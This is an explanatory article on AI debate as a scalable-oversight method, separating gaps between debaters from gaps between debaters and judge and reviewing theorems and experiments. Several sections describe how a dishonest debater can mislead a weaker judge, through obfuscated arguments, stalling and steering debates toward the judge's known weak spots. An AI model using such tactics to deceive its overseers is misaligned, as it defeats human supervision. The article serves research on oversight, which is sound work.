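# The two capability gaps in AI debate: debater against debater, and debaters against judge

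## What are the two capability gaps in AI debate?

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more, or reason better, than whoever checks their work. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a less capable model, reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for supervision methods that stay accurate as AI systems improve.

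*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two debaters. Both see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and the judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as it can. The debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. After training, the system can answer without a debate.

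Debate is used because the judge often cannot check an answer alone. Ordinary human feedback works when a person can recognise a good result, even one they could not produce. Someone who could never program a robot to do a backflip can still see whether it has done one. Such feedback stops working when the flaw in an answer is too subtle for the person to spot. Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice, one debater, proposes Alaska. Bob, the other, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who saw only the two opening answers might have picked Bali without thinking about passports. A judge who stopped after Alice's reply might have picked Alaska, unaware of the expedited service. Because the debaters search for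 the relevant arguments, the judge has to assess only the last small point in dispute.

All this depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues think should be tested in each setting. They are optimistic partly because of an analogy with complexity theory, in which a judge with little computing time can solve far harder problems by watching a debate than by working alone.

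### The triangle

The three parties make a triangle, and each side of it is a difference in capability. Write D1 and D2 for the debaters and J for the judge, as Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, do, and let c stand for capability at the task in hand. Then:

- debater-debater gap = c(D1) − c(D2)
- debater-judge gap = c(D) − c(J), where D is either debater

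Irving and colleagues want the debater-debater gap to be zero, a condition known as parity. They write that the debaters must be "approximately matched in strength" because a debater who is too strong may tell lies that the opponent cannot refute. The debater-judge gap is the reason for having a debate, since a judge as able as the debaters would need them much less. In 2018 nobody knew how wide that gap could safely be. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) listed as an open question whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

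When the debaters differ in capability, each has its own gap with the judge, and the difference between those two gaps is the gap between the debaters. An experimenter who upgrades only one debater therefore changes both that debater's gap with the judge and the gap between the debaters, and cannot tell from the judge's errors alone which change caused them.

| Change to an evenly matched debate | Debater-debater gap | Debater-judge gap |
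| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker judge | stays at zero | widens for both debaters |
| Better model in both debaters' seats | stays at zero | widens for both debaters |
| Better model in one debater's seat | opens | widens for that debater only |
| Judge loses access to a source text | stays at zero | widens for both, in information only |

Subtracting one capability from another is a useful way to keep track of what an experiment changed, but capability is not really a single number, and arguing and judging are different skills.

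### Two lawyers and a jury

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the plain-language announcement of the proposal, compares the debaters to expert witnesses trying to convince a jury. The courtroom comparison also shows why the two gaps cause different problems.

Suppose a homeowner sues an electrician over a house fire. The lawyers are equally good and the jurors know nothing about wiring. The electrician's expert has written a report that puts the start of the fire in the wrong room. The homeowner's lawyer notices the error and questions the expert about it, and the jurors see the problem.

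Now suppose the homeowner's lawyer is a beginner and misses the mistake. The jurors never hear of it, so however carefully they deliberate, they are working from an incomplete record. This favours the party with the better lawyer. If the parties swapped lawyers and held the trial again, the other party would tend to win.

In another version of the trial, the good lawyer is back but the jurors cannot read a floor plan. The homeowner's lawyer raises the mistake as before and the electrician's lawyer replies, but the jurors cannot tell who has the better point. They fall back on the lawyers' manner, or on what they already thought of electricians. Swapping the lawyers now changes little. The jurors may still be biased, but the bias is for or against one side's case, whichever lawyer presents it.

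The two gaps need different remedies. Teaching jurors to read floor plans does little about a question that no lawyer asked. If jurors can't follow either lawyer, pairing lawyers of equal skill won't help them much. The remedies overlap somewhat, because a sharp juror might notice the wrong room unaided or see through a trick that the beginner failed to challenge.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) cites an old complaint against adversarial trials, that the outcome depends on how skilled the advocates are. It points out that AI debate might avoid this problem in a way courts can't, by having the same model argue both sides. The gap between debaters and judge can't be remedied in the same way. Using a third copy of the model as the judge would close the gap, but debate is meant for cases where the judge is less capable than the debaters.

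### Self-play, cross-play and consultancy

Self-play is a debate between two copies of the same model. Irving and colleagues proposed it as an easy way to make the debaters equally capable. Cross-play deliberately creates a capability gap between the debaters by using different models, or differently optimised versions of one model. Khan and colleagues used both. They ran a cross-play tournament to rank 20 debaters by Elo rating, a skill score fitted to wins and losses. They then ran separate self-play debates to measure judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer.

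Two debaters with identical weights do not have identical chances of winning. One may speak first, which Irving and colleagues noted could help or hurt it. In most experiments, the experimenters also assign one debater the correct answer to defend (the honest debater) and the other an incorrect one (the dishonest debater). Khan and colleagues caution, about their own results, that a model trained to be honest may be poor at the dishonest role. Parity therefore means equal capability, not equal odds of winning. If debate works, the honest debater should win well over half the time against an equally capable opponent.

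Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI, the consultant, argues to the judge for an answer that the experimenters assign. That answer is correct half the time. The judge can ask questions but hears no opponent. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its output. Raters who cannot tell true from false may reward whatever sounds true. The researchers doubled the consultant's text allowance per turn so that the judge could read as much argument as two debaters would supply.

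Consultancy has only one speaker, so the only capability gap is between consultant and judge. If the same model fills every speaking role, comparing debate with consultancy isolates the effect of adding an equally capable opponent, but doesn't show what an unequal opponent would do. The comparison may also make debate look better than it is. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that a consultant who must argue for the wrong answer half the time is probably an easy baseline to beat. They also compare debate with a judge who answers the question without help.

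### A judge who knows less and a judge who reasons less well

In 2018 most AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks, which made it hard to set up a debate between systems more capable than their judge. Irving and colleagues instead gave the debaters information that the judge could not see, so that an advantage in knowledge stood in for an advantage in reasoning. In their first experiment, the debaters saw a whole image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the four or six pixels that the debaters chose to reveal.

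Michael and colleagues applied the same device to text, using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading questions about long passages. They chose questions about science-fiction stories averaging some 27,700 characters, and kept only those that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but all readers got right with unlimited time. The debaters read the story, while the judge saw only the question, two answers (one correct, one tempting but wrong) and what the debaters wrote. Each debater had 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 for quotations verified by the software, so together they could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story per round this way. Fiction was useful because general knowledge gives the judge little help. In 91% of the debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

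This is information asymmetry, a debater-judge gap created by withholding material from the judge. Khan and colleagues also used QuALITY, and their baselines indicate the gap's size. Language-model judges scored 48%, about chance, with only the question and the two options, and 92.5% with the full text. The 48% score also answers a worry that Michael and colleagues raise, that a model might remember these public-domain stories from its training data even when the text is withheld.

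Khan and colleagues describe their judges as "otherwise as capable" as the debaters, and in their main comparison GPT-4-Turbo filled both roles. A debater can make up for such a judge's ignorance with a certified quotation, since the judge can then reason from the missing fact as well as the debaters can. A judge who reasons less well than the debaters may have all the relevant information and still be unable to tell whether a conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, which the debaters narrow to one inference about mathematical objects the judge has never heard of. A quotation would not help a judge who cannot check that inference.

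Michael and colleagues call the gap in their QuALITY experiments a "limited notion of expertise gap", and Khan and colleagues, who also used QuALITY, note that future models may exceed their supervisors in reasoning or in some other skill. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report that debate's advantage on QuALITY shrinks when the judge can see the passage. They infer that part of the benefit comes from debaters fetching evidence rather than from better checking by the judge. That seems right, so a good result on QuALITY is evidence about only one kind of debater-judge gap.

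Later experiments have tried to create the other kind of gap. Kenton and colleagues added what they call closed tasks, including mathematics and logic questions, where the judge sees everything the debaters see but is a weaker model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters and varied only the judge. The judges ranged from small open models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to GPT-5.2, and also included 507 human participants. They used benchmark leaderboards to establish that the debater ranked above the model judges. A difference in rank captures more than a difference in access to a text, but it is a coarse measure, and they concede that the gap was narrow for the proprietary judges.

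### Why the two gaps get mixed up

Much of the confusion comes from terminology. Michael and colleagues used "expertise gap" to mean that their judges had not read the story. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls this a "capability gap" when it describes their work, which suggests that the judges were less able, when they were only less informed. A reader could also take "capability gap" to mean a mismatch between the debaters if the words "between the debaters and judge" are left out.

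"Strong" is even more ambiguous because it is used for both gaps. Khan and colleagues use "stronger" for a model that has the story when the judge does not, and also for a debater with a higher Elo rating than other debaters. Kenton and colleagues write of a gap between weak judges and strong models, but also of "stronger debaters", whom they ranked by cross-play wins. So the finding that stronger debaters raise judge accuracy is easy to misread as a finding about a strong debater facing a weak one. In Khan and colleagues' accuracy tests, each debater faced a copy of itself, so there was no gap between debaters. Elasky and colleagues call their set-up "weak-to-strong", meaning a weak judge and strong debaters, but the phrase could equally describe a weak debater facing a strong one.

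Model size adds to the confusion, because it is often the figure that readers see first, and sometimes the only one. A label like "122B/35B", giving two models' sizes in billions of parameters, could describe two unequal debaters or a debater and its judge. In Elasky and colleagues' code experiments it is the debater and the judge. They also report how many problems each model solves alone, which shows how little the sizes reveal:

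| Debater and judge | Size ratio | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | about 3.5 to 1 | 73.7% | 65.2% | 8.5 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 6 to 1 | 67.7% | 59.0% | 8.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | about 9 to 1 | 65.2% | 52.0% | 13.2 points |

Debate did better than consultancy only for the pair with the smallest ratio. In these experiments, one debater proposes a solution and the other, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it. Across these three pairs and two more on logic puzzles, whether the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones predicted where debate would help, while the judge's solo ability did not. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are enough to support this as a hypothesis but too few to establish it as a general law.

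## Why does the theory want equal debaters but allow a weaker judge?

The theory of debate comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. The first theorem, from 2018, allows the debaters to be vastly more capable than the judge but assumes that both debaters play perfectly. Later theorems don't assume perfect play, and some even allow the dishonest debater to be far more powerful than the honest one, though only for certain kinds of question.

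### What a judge can decide with help

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. Polynomial time is the usual rough test of whether a computation is feasible. An algorithm whose running time doubles with every extra digit in the question fails this test and soon becomes too slow to use.

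Working alone, such a judge can answer only the questions in a class called P. If an AI proposes solutions, the judge can also answer questions in NP, whose answers are easy to check once someone has found them, like a finished sudoku. If a second AI can reply to the first, the judge can settle whether the first has a claim that survives every possible reply. When the number of statements in the debate can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can answer any question in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on turns.

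The theorem says that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play gives the right answer after polynomially many statements. In symbols, a debate about a question q settles whether

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

where H is the judge, the even-numbered statements are Alice's and the odd-numbered ones are Bob's. The line reads: Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a next statement such that, whatever Bob replies, and so on, until the judge finds for her. Optimal play means that each debater makes a winning statement whenever one exists.

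### Narrowing a dispute to one claim

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes to show how a weak judge manages this. In a small version, Alice says there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must also say how many fall in each half of the range, and her two counts must add up to her total. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong too. Bob names a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half again, and they continue until a single number is left.

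| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Half that Bob disputes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 + 3 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 15 |

Alice has now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge tests it, finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and declares Bob the winner. The judge has added a few small numbers and tested one number for primality, without counting the primes. The amount of work this saves grows quickly with the size of the problem. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits, far too many for anyone to test, but a debate about how many of them are prime takes only about 1,000 rounds.

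Every row of the table depends on good play. Bob has to know which half is wrong, and if he disputes a half that Alice has counted correctly, she can tell the truth from then on and win. If he chooses correctly 99% of the time, his chance of making no mistakes in 1,000 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. An honest Alice has just as little room for error, because if she miscounts any range by one, Bob can win by repeatedly disputing the half that contains the mistake.

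The theorem allows the widest possible gap between debaters and judge, giving the debaters unlimited computing power and the judge only polynomial time. It assumes that the debaters are equally capable, but also that both are as capable as possible. Equality alone isn't enough, because if two debaters are equally bad at counting primes, the judge learns little from which of them wins.

Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They accept that no real system will play optimally, but hope that near-optimal debaters will still try to be honest, even if they sometimes miss arguments. They describe this hope as far from a solid argument. It is also unclear whether training would bring debaters close to optimal play.

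### When the honest debater has less computing power

In an interactive proof, a polynomial-time verifier can check the work of a single all-powerful prover, with no second prover to oppose it, and this also works for every problem in PSPACE. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains that this result doesn't carry over to human oversight because it applies to tasks with a precise mathematical definition. Human judgement is more like a black box, which the verifier can consult but not look inside, and the single-prover theorem is false with a black box. Making two provers compete gets round this problem, which is a good theoretical reason to have an opponent.

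Their main contribution concerns how much work the honest debater must do. In the 2018 framework, that debater may have to simulate exponentially many steps of a computation. In doubly-efficient debate, polynomially many steps are enough, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The simplest version to follow has three stages:

1. Alice writes out every step of the computation that leads to her answer, T steps in all.
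2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier steps it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those steps and checks whether the one that Bob named follows from the others.

If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one of her steps doesn't follow from the steps before it, and Bob can find that step by doing the computation himself. If her computation is correct, Bob has no error to find. Extra computing power doesn't help the dishonest debater in either case, because it can't make a wrong step right. Each debater's workload grows only slightly faster than T, while the number of human judgements stays constant. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts a legal contract, where a human rater would look at a small, fixed number of sentences however long the contract was.

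Human judgements are noisy, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version in which different people may answer the same question differently. In their example, a researcher wants a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, and the review should leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice excludes a study and estimates that three-quarters of people would agree it was flawed. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study, and Alice wins if the share who find it flawed is close enough to three-quarters.

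Noise also lets a dishonest Alice cheat in a new way, a problem Irving and colleagues had left open. In a long random simulation, she could pick the random outcomes herself so that each step looked plausible but the final result was very unlikely. The 2023 protocol prevents this by having both debaters contribute a random number at each step. The outcome depends on the sum, so neither debater can control it alone. Each number comes from an independent copy of the debater that cannot communicate with the original, so the debater cannot tailor it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this cross-examination.

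The guarantee holds only if a person could, at least in principle, check the whole argument by reading it from beginning to end, and if the argument's length is polynomial. The debaters must also be able to predict human judgements very accurately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede "may attribute too much power to these systems".

The last condition applies to noisy judgements. An error of 1/T at each of T steps could add up to a large final error, so the computation must not be too sensitive to small changes in people's answers. Formally, if the chance of a "yes" shifts by at most ε on every question put to people, the chance that the final answer is "yes" must shift by less than Kε, for some constant K. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the method saves effort only when K is well below the square root of T.

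Doubly-efficient debate therefore works however much stronger the opponent is, as long as the honest debater can still carry out the computation. If the honest debater falls below that minimum, the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They fixed various problems with the rules, but had no fix for one they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They thought this might be an important limitation of debate.

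*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates the problem with an example about prime numbers. Suppose x is the product of two large primes and has 2,048 binary digits, and Alice claims that x is prime. She argues that x has no divisor between 2 and its square root, and splits this claim into sub-claims, one for each of several smaller ranges. Only the sub-claim for the range that contains the smaller prime factor is false.

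Bob knows that Alice is wrong, because fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. But to say which range she is wrong about, he would have to know roughly where the factor lies, and nobody has published a feasible way to factor ordinary numbers of this size. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, but she didn't need to know that to build her argument. If Bob guesses among q ranges in each of d rounds, his chance of following the error to the end is 1/qᵈ. Here there are roughly 2¹⁰²⁴ possible divisors, so in practice he never succeeds.

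The judge can't just take Bob's word that there is a mistake somewhere, since a dishonest Bob would say the same about a sound argument. (A fast test would settle this particular question without a debate. The worry is about questions for which the judge has no such test.)

Although Alice and Bob are equally able in this example, Alice can produce a flawed argument in polynomial time, while Bob may need exponential time to find the flaw. Equal ability therefore doesn't guarantee a fair debate, and using two copies of the same model doesn't help, because the imbalance comes from the debaters' roles. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem only because it gives Bob unlimited computing power, so he could factor x.

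Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by leaving such arguments out. Alice would have to write out every division up to the square root of x, which no debater could do. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this excludes a lot. An AI may be able to work something out in a fairly short computation that it can follow, while the version a person could check is too long for the AI to write down. Debaters would then want to use the short version as a guide and explore only a small part of the long one, but the natural ways of doing this bring back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

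### Estimating errors instead of finding them

In prover-estimator debate, the reply from 2025, Alice, the prover, still breaks the question into sub-claims, but Bob, the estimator, gives them probabilities instead of having to pick out the false one. The idea rests on computational indistinguishability, which means that no feasible computation can tell two things apart. If Alice has hidden her error so well that she can't find it either, the false sub-claim looks just like the true ones to both of them. Bob can then spread his doubt over all of them, and Alice can't challenge him with a better estimate.

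The protocol has a stability condition because small errors in Bob's probabilities remain. Alice must be able to break the question down so that small errors in the sub-claims don't overturn the conclusion. Her argument about x fails this condition badly, because a single false range invalidates it.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes two further weaknesses in the prover-estimator guarantee. The guarantee holds only on average over a set of questions, so the debaters could still be dishonest on a small share of them. It also ensures only that for each dishonest strategy Alice might use, Bob has some strategy that beats it (a Stackelberg equilibrium). Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways, so he may have to keep adapting to her.

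Their own protocol covers exactly the same class of problems but makes honesty a dominant strategy, so an honest debater with the correct answer does best whatever the opponent does. The guarantee also holds for every individual question.

When Alice presents her sub-claims, Bob can now either show that her argument is too fragile, in which case she loses at once, or choose a sub-claim at random for the debate to continue on. Suppose Alice argues that most of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption by saying that 66 of them do. If most of the papers don't support it, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 sub-claims are false. Bob then has about a one in four chance of picking a false one at random, without knowing anything about the papers. But if Alice says that only 50 of the 99 support her, the rules treat her argument as too fragile, because a single false sub-claim would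 reverse the result and Bob could be sure of finding it only by checking all 50.

Li and colleagues turn this into a general rule with a measure called fractional block sensitivity. Take Alice's answers to her sub-claims, and call a set B of sub-claims sensitive if reversing all the answers in it would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight tᵢ of zero or more, and makes the total weight as small as possible:

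minimise Σᵢ tᵢ, such that the weights in every sensitive set B add up to at least 1

The minimum is the fractional block sensitivity. If it exceeds an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses. If not, Bob picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. When Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all the sub-claims she got wrong would reverse it, so those sub-claims form a sensitive set. Their weights add up to at least 1, and the total is at most ρ, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. For an argument that needs all q of its sub-claims to be true, like Alice's argument about x, every weight must be 1 and the sensitivity is q. For a majority vote with two-thirds in favour, the sensitivity is 4.

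Over d levels of argument, Bob's chance of following an error down to a claim that the judge can check is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that chance is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 runs of the debate are enough to catch a false answer 95% of the time. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, the judge would have to check 970,299 claims at the bottom to cover them all. An honest Alice wins every run, so repeating the debate only takes her more time.

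An honest Alice must be able to answer every sub-claim and find an argument that is stable enough, while Bob only needs to understand how the argument fits together. The proof also sets no limit on a dishonest Alice's computing power. In theory, then, Bob could be a much weaker debater than Alice and still do his job.

The rules also reject some correct answers. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support Alice, she is right but loses unless she can find a more robust argument. Li and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that a chain of fuzzy human judgements shouldn't depend on any single one, which seems reasonable. They also prove that no protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. Any method that treats human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρᵈ consultations to check such an argument, even if Bob is honest and works with the judge. They think researchers will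 have to relax the black-box assumption to go further.

| Protocol | What the honest debater must be able to do | Computing power of the opponent | What the judge checks | Questions covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate (2018) | Play optimally, with unlimited computing power | Unlimited | One final claim | All of PSPACE |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Carry out the computation and predict human judgements accurately | Unlimited | A constant number of steps, or about K² if judgements are noisy | Those with an argument of polynomial length that a person could check in full |
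| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | As Bob, find a strategy that beats the one Alice is using | Limited | Claims at the bottom of the argument | Those with a stable argument |
| Li and colleagues' protocol (2026) | As Alice, answer the sub-claims and find a stable argument; as Bob, measure its sensitivity | Unlimited | One final claim in each run | The same as prover-estimator debate |

### Unfair questions and unequal debaters

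In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) used game theory and found that even perfect, equally matched debaters can mislead a judge with limited patience. In their model, which they call feature debate, a debater reveals one true fact about the world each turn. The judge updates correctly on each fact but stops listening after a fixed number of turns.

Suppose the question is whether all 20 parts of a machine work. Each part has a 50% chance of working, and each debater has ten turns. In fact, all 20 parts work. The honest debater has time to show that ten of them work, while the opponent talks about something else. The judge then puts the chance that the other ten all work at 1 in 1,024, and rejects the correct answer. Kovařík and Carey call this an unfair question, because one side has far more to prove. The judge goes wrong partly because the model has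 it ignore the fact that debaters choose what to reveal, whereas a shrewder judge might wonder why the opponent never named a broken part.

A dishonest debater can also stall by raising a problem that sounds serious and takes several turns to explain away. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking for such failures by swapping the order in which the debaters speak. If the swap changes the result a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. In their model, the worst-case error is at least half of the resulting change in the judge's final belief.

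All of this assumes optimal debaters. Kovařík and Carey leave unequal debaters to future work, but they expect stronger debaters to sometimes win from positions that favour their weaker opponents, as strong Go players do. They also think a losing debater might deliberately complicate the argument in the hope of a lucky win. No theorem supports these predictions. To model the gap, they propose giving both debaters the same algorithm but different amounts of computation, for example by letting one search through more possible continuations before each move. Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits used a similar search, with 10,000 trial continuations per move for both sides, so reducing the number for one side would be an easy way to create a gap between the debaters. Experiments with unequal debaters came later.

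### How weak can the judge be?

The theorems require little of the judge, except that it be right, or at least right often enough, about whatever claim the debate ends on. Irving and colleagues conclude that there must be some threshold of judging ability above which only the capacity of the AI systems limits what debate can do in practice. Nobody had established whether people are above it. Below the threshold, better debaters would not help, because they could narrow a dispute to the decisive point and the judge would still get that point wrong.

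Irving and colleagues worry in particular about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. A debate follows only one line of argument, so Bob's rebuttal might rest on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge rejects. They suggest remedies such as taking a majority vote among judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, and training judges. If people judge some kinds of question badly, it may be enough to know which kinds and avoid them. Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) argues that only experiments on people can resolve uncertainties about human rationality, emotion and bias. The mathematics can show that a minimum exists for an idealised judge, but not whether a particular person meets it.

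Long debates may raise the minimum ability a judge needs. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. The theory still works for such a judge, just as someone can referee a game of Go by checking each move against the rules and counting the final score. But the researchers suspect real people would make more mistakes judging this way.

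A judge's average accuracy may also be a poor guide to whether it is good enough, because a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards the judge's weak spots. In the handwritten-digit experiment, when the judge saw randomly chosen pixels, its errors were spread fairly widely across the digits. When debaters chose the pixels, the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, with 5s particularly easy to pass off as 8s and 4s as 9s. Irving and colleagues think this was probably a side effect of a rule that debaters could reveal only non-zero pixels, which stopped an honest debater from pointing to a blank area where an 8 would have ink.

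Doubly-efficient debate can cope with inconsistent judges, because asking several people averages out the noise. It doesn't cover judges who reliably give the wrong answer to certain questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether any debate protocol could tolerate such errors, even on a small set of questions.

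## How can the two gaps be measured separately?

In a theorem, a debater's capability is its computing power, but experimenters have to infer a language model's debating ability from judges' verdicts. Each verdict depends on both debaters and the judge, so a single accuracy figure reflects both gaps. To address this, Khan and colleagues ran two kinds of debate, one to compare the debaters with each other and one to test the judge.

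### From verdicts to ratings

Khan and colleagues write a match as (D1, D2, J). D1 argues for the first answer to every question in a set, D2 argues for the second, and J picks one answer to each question. D1's win rate is the share of questions on which J picks D1's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so the debaters swap sides and play the match again. The average of D1's two win rates, ω̄₁, can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. If it is above one half, D1 is the more persuasive debater.

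To put many debaters on one scale, the researchers convert win rates into aggregate Elo ratings, E₁ and E₂:

ω̄₁(D1, D2, J) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, 200 points means 76%, and 400 points means 91%. Only differences between ratings matter, so Khan and colleagues set the plain version of Claude 2.1 at zero.

With an answer key, each debater can also have a correct rating, Eᶜ, for its debates on the correct side, and an incorrect rating, Eᴵ, for the others. When D1 has all the correct answers, its win rate is:

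ω_C(D1, D2, J) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ᴵ − E₁ᶜ)/400))

The difference Eᶜ − Eᴵ is the debater's correct-side advantage.

Khan and colleagues define judge accuracy as the accuracy of a self-play match, (D, D, J). If the ratings carry over to self-play, using D for both debaters in the last formula cancels out D's general persuasiveness, so accuracy depends only on D's correct-side advantage. Two debaters with equal correct-side advantages would then produce the same accuracy, even if one were much more persuasive overall.

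### The tournament

The 20 debaters were seven versions of GPT-4-Turbo, seven of Claude 2.1, five of GPT-3.5-Turbo and one of Claude 1.3. Versions of the same model differed in how much selection and revision went into each argument. In best-of-N, the debater writes N arguments and GPT-4-Turbo, which has not seen the story, picks the most persuasive. In critique-and-refinement, a model writes N critiques of a draft and the debater revises its argument using the most helpful one. Both methods change how persuasive a debater is without retraining it, so the tournament could include small differences in skill as well as large ones.

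Khan and colleagues used a Swiss-style tournament, in which each round pairs players with similar records who have not met before. The four rounds took 40 matches, compared with the 190 needed to pair every debater with every other. The debaters played each match twice, swapping sides, on 291 QuALITY questions with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, which gave 80 win rates. The researchers then chose the ratings that best predicted those win rates. Another rating method, TrueSkill, ranked the debaters in the same order.

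The Swiss format saves money but gives little direct evidence about the largest gaps. The top-ranked debater (GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32) never faced the bottom-ranked one (plain GPT-3.5-Turbo). The rating gap between them comes from a chain of other matches, so it relies on the Elo formula being right.

The self-play debates used 400 different questions, again with GPT-4-Turbo judging. Using cross-play for the debater-debater gap and self-play for accuracy separates the two measurements, but it doesn't measure accuracy when the debaters are unequal. The published cross-play results list one win rate per pair for each judge, which shows which debater was more persuasive, but not how often the judge was right when the weaker debater had the correct answer.

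Khan and colleagues recommend optimizing debaters for Elo rating rather than judge accuracy, because debaters can raise accuracy by conceding. Models often concede when they have to defend a wrong answer. A model that always did so would give the judge 100% accuracy in self-play, but it would be no help on a question whose answer it didn't know. Conceding loses debates, so it lowers a debater's Elo rating.

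Ratings also work on questions with no agreed answers, where accuracy has no meaning. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, used the same measures on 145 such questions about morals and opinions. Four models debated one another, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged every debate. The researchers couldn't split the ratings into correct and incorrect, so they split them by whether a model was defending the position it had held beforehand. Models were more persuasive when defending that position. When debaters took turns, the one who spoke second had a significant advantage, which an experimenter who always let the same model speak second could mistake for a gap in skill.

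### What a mismatch does to accuracy

To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose both debaters have a correct-side advantage of 200 points. This is realistic because it implies 76% accuracy when the debaters are equally skilled, about what GPT-4-Turbo judges achieved with Khan and colleagues' most persuasive debaters. Any difference in skill then adds to the honest debater's lead or subtracts from it.

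| Honest debater's skill | Honest debater's overall lead | Judge accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 points stronger | 400 | 91% |
| Equal | 200 | 76% |
| 200 points weaker | 0 | 50% |
| 400 points weaker | −200 | 24% |

The judge is right about half the time when the honest debater is 200 points weaker, and less than half the time when the honest debater is 400 points weaker.

Suppose an experimenter takes two debaters 200 points apart and randomly assigns one of them to defend the correct answer. The judge's accuracy is 91% when the stronger debater is honest and 50% when it is dishonest. Each case occurs half the time, so average accuracy is about 70%. This is only six percentage points below the accuracy for equally matched debaters, even though the judge does no better than chance in half the debates. With a 400-point gap, the average is still 60%.

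A single pair of debaters is enough to estimate both quantities if they argue both ways round, with an answer key, and accuracy is reported separately for each arrangement. Here accuracy is 91% when the stronger debater argues the correct side and 50% when the weaker one does, which correspond to honest leads of 400 and 0 points. Half the sum of these leads is 200 points, the advantage of arguing the correct side. Half their difference is also 200 points, the gap between the debaters. Averaging the results first makes the two quantities impossible to separate and shrinks the apparent gap between the debaters. The stronger debater wins 70% of its debates overall, a lead of only about 150 points.

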